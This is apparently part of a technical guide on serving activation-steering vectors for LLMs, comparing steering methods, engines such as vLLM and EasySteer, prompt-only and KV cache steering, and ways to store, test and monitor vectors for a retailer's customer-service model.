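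The choice of software can matter more for speed than the number of vectors. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) used a common steering library on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Each token took about 10 milliseconds without steering and 15 with it, and the gap was wider with 16 requests at once. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) gave a demonstration with Phi-3 Mini. A run on vLLM took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, while the steered run took 25.1 seconds on Hugging Face Transformers, the library that many researchers use.

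EasySteer's reported speedup of 10.8 to 22.3 times also comes from a comparison with tools that run on Transformers, so it reflects the speed of the engine more than the low overhead of steering. If the retailer's instruction is already cached, a prompt could well be faster than an always-on vector. The retailer should therefore time both on its own server before choosing steering to save money.

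### Steering the prompt only

Steering only the prompt avoids extra computation at every answer token. The method in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* adds a trained vector to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. This changes the keys and values that the model stores for the prompt and uses to generate the answer.

The table compares the method with a written instruction and with a similarly trained vector applied at every token. The AxBench score is out of 2. The mathematics score is the percentage of correct answers on a short version of GSM8K while the model is steered towards a concept.

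| Method | Gemma 2 9B: AxBench | Gemma 2 9B: mathematics | Qwen2.5 32B: AxBench | Qwen2.5 32B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customisation | – | 93.0 | – | 97.0 |
| Written instruction | 1.075 | 88.6 | 1.060 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 0.886 | 4.2 | 0.982 | 6.9 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.905 | 66.8 | 1.102 | 79.2 |

Steering four tokens expressed the concepts slightly better than steering all of them, and it reduced mathematics performance much less. The drop was still 18 to 26 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the instruction. Steering was also weaker on the mathematics prompts, which run to about 1,000 tokens. On these prompts, the overall steering score for Gemma 2 9B was 0.58 with four steered tokens and 0.75 with all of them, although the larger Qwen model did better with four.

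The method also learns the steering strength during training, so developers don't have to search for it for each vector. Setting this up can take 768 more training runs than the usual method, which tries 14 strengths for every vector, so it saves work overall only after about 55 vectors. It therefore suits a service with many settings better than a retailer with one. The retailer also couldn't reuse its difference-in-means vector, because prompt-only steering needs a vector trained for the purpose.

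Steering the first two tokens creates the caching problem again, because every later token in the prompt attends to them. Steering only the last few tokens leaves the shared instructions untouched but can be less effective. In a smaller test on ten concepts with Gemma 2 9B, steering the last four tokens scored 0.77, while steering the first two and last two scored 0.92. On Qwen2.5 32B, the scores were 1.08 and 1.16, respectively.

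KV cache steering changes the stored keys and values directly. Belitsky and colleagues let the model read the prompt, then edit the entries for its final token once at every layer:

K′ = K + c_k S_k

V′ = V + c_v S_v

Here K and V are the stored key and value, S_k and S_v are steering vectors computed by difference in means, and c_k and c_v are their strengths. Steering changes only one position, so other customers can still use the cached instructions before it. Each token took about 10 milliseconds, the same as without steering.

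Belitsky and colleagues used the method mainly to make models reason step by step. On Llama 3.1 70B, it raised accuracy on a subset of the MATH benchmark from 66.2% to 73.6%. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.3% to 75.8%. The smaller model's answers also grew from 156 to 297 tokens on average, so a complete reply would take almost twice as long to generate, even though each token took no longer.

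Separate vectors for five reasoning styles had mixed success on a very small model. With the vectors for three common styles, such as numbered steps, 90% to 95% of answers followed the intended style, but with those for the two rarer styles, only 15% and 35% did. The method seems less suited to inserting concepts. When *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tried it on ten AxBench concepts with Qwen2.5 32B, it scored 0.180, against 0.919 for a trained vector applied at every token. That test used borrowed steering strengths instead of tuned ones, so the method might do somewhat better with tuning.

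### Tools for serving and development

According to Ko and Chen, vLLM without a plug-in can apply LoRA adapters and read a model's hidden states, but it can't change activations. A company that doesn't want a plug-in could train a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which works much like a steering vector.

In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM plug-in, updated in November 2026, that supplies the missing function. It builds steering into the CUDA graphs, and each request can have its own method, strength, layer and vector. They report that decoding slows only slightly, but warn that editing many activations or running heavy computations can make the server much less usable.

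Plug-ins depend on parts of vLLM that change quickly. The release notes for *v0.29.0* list 594 code changes, including one that made a new component for running models the default for all models. vLLM Hook v1 works with this component, whereas the plug-in's original version modified the engine in a different way. The retailer should therefore keep both the engine and the plug-in at fixed versions, and test them together before upgrading either.

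The vLLM-Lens plug-in can now read and steer activations in trillion-parameter models. In one test, it applied three lie-detection probes to 371 conversations, using machines with four H100s each. This took just under 2 minutes for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on one machine, and 4 minutes 26 seconds for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on four machines. In another test, with a 30-billion-parameter model on one processor, reading activations at a single layer made generation about 20% slower than plain vLLM. Both tests read activations without changing them, so they didn't measure how well a trillion-parameter model responds to steering.

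The retailer has to decide which method to serve before choosing a serving plug-in. IBM's toolkit *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lets developers compare methods. It groups them by what they change: the input, the weights or architecture, the internal state, or the output process. A developer can combine several methods in one "steering pipeline", then score different pipelines on the same task.

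The toolkit splits activation steering into four components: one to compute the vector, one to select the layer, one to change the activation, and a gate that controls whether the change applies at each step. A developer can replace one component and keep the rest. With the warmth vector, for example, a developer could easily compare a gate that is always open with one that opens only for complaints.

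The toolkit can also test a range of strengths automatically. Miehling and colleagues demonstrated this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a method that increases the model's attention to the instructions in its prompt. Strengths of about 10 to 15 worked best. At higher strengths, the model followed instructions less well and gave worse answers.

AI Steerability 360 runs on Transformers, so it is better for development than for serving many customers. After choosing a method with it, the retailer would have to move that method to a faster engine and repeat the main tests, because the new engine might steer different tokens or a different part of the layer.

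### Keeping vectors working

A vector is easy to store. One with 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes about 8 kilobytes, so a thousand take about 8 megabytes. But a vector is useless without a record of how to apply it. vLLM Hook's configuration files name the model and can give the steering method, the strength, the layers and the vector's location. The retailer should also record the exact model version, the chat format, which tokens to steer, the contrast pairs and the latest test results.

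The contrast pairs are the most valuable part of this record because they can still be used after the model changes, when the vector may not work. A vector with 4,096 numbers can't be added to a model whose activations have 3,584. Even if the sizes match, further training may have changed what the direction does. Stolfo and colleagues found that some vectors transfer between versions of a model, but the retailer can't count on this. After each model update, it should rebuild the vector from the saved pairs, tune the strength again and repeat the behaviour and safety tests.

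Quantisation calls for the same care. It stores the weights at lower precision, which can shrink an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to 4. Rounding the weights changes the activations slightly at every layer. The old vector will still have the right dimensions, but its best strength may have changed, and a setting that only just passed the earlier tests may fail. It is safest to build and test the vector on the quantised model that customers will use.

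Ready-made vectors need testing too. EasySteer provides vectors and examples for eight areas, including style, personality and sentiment. In one demonstration, a model steered towards happiness had to comfort someone whose dog had died, and called the loss of a pet "a very special and joyful occasion". A warmth vector could easily make a customer-service model too cheerful when it responds to complaints.

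Once the setting is live, the server can monitor the activations as well as change them. The retailer could track how far each reply's activations lie along the warmth direction and investigate a sudden shift after an update. It should take this reading before adding the vector, because adding it raises the reading even if the reply is no warmer. Someone still has to read a sample of replies, since the measurement can't detect errors such as a wrong delivery date.

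Monitoring of this kind can add little delay. Ko and Chen tested a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. On Granite 3.1 8B, a run took 1.060 seconds without detection, 1.072 seconds with a detector that used the model's own attention, and 1.153 seconds with a second language model run to check for the attack.

### Who has access

All of this requires control over the computer that runs the model, so customers of a closed model can steer it only if the provider offers steering as a service.

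Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted steering service, in December 2024. The company ran the models, so customers could adjust features without hosting a model themselves. By February 2026, it had withdrawn the interface, for reasons that are unclear. Possible reasons include weak demand, high running costs, concern about misuse and a change of business strategy. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence about how well hosted steering worked, but it shows the risk of building a product on one provider's controls.

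Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, has an interactive steering tool that is useful for trying out an idea. For a product, it is more dependable to host an open-weight model with a plug-in such as vLLM Hook or EasySteer. A retailer that prefers a hosted service should keep its own contrast pairs, to rebuild the vector elsewhere, and a tested prompt to use if the provider stops offering steering.
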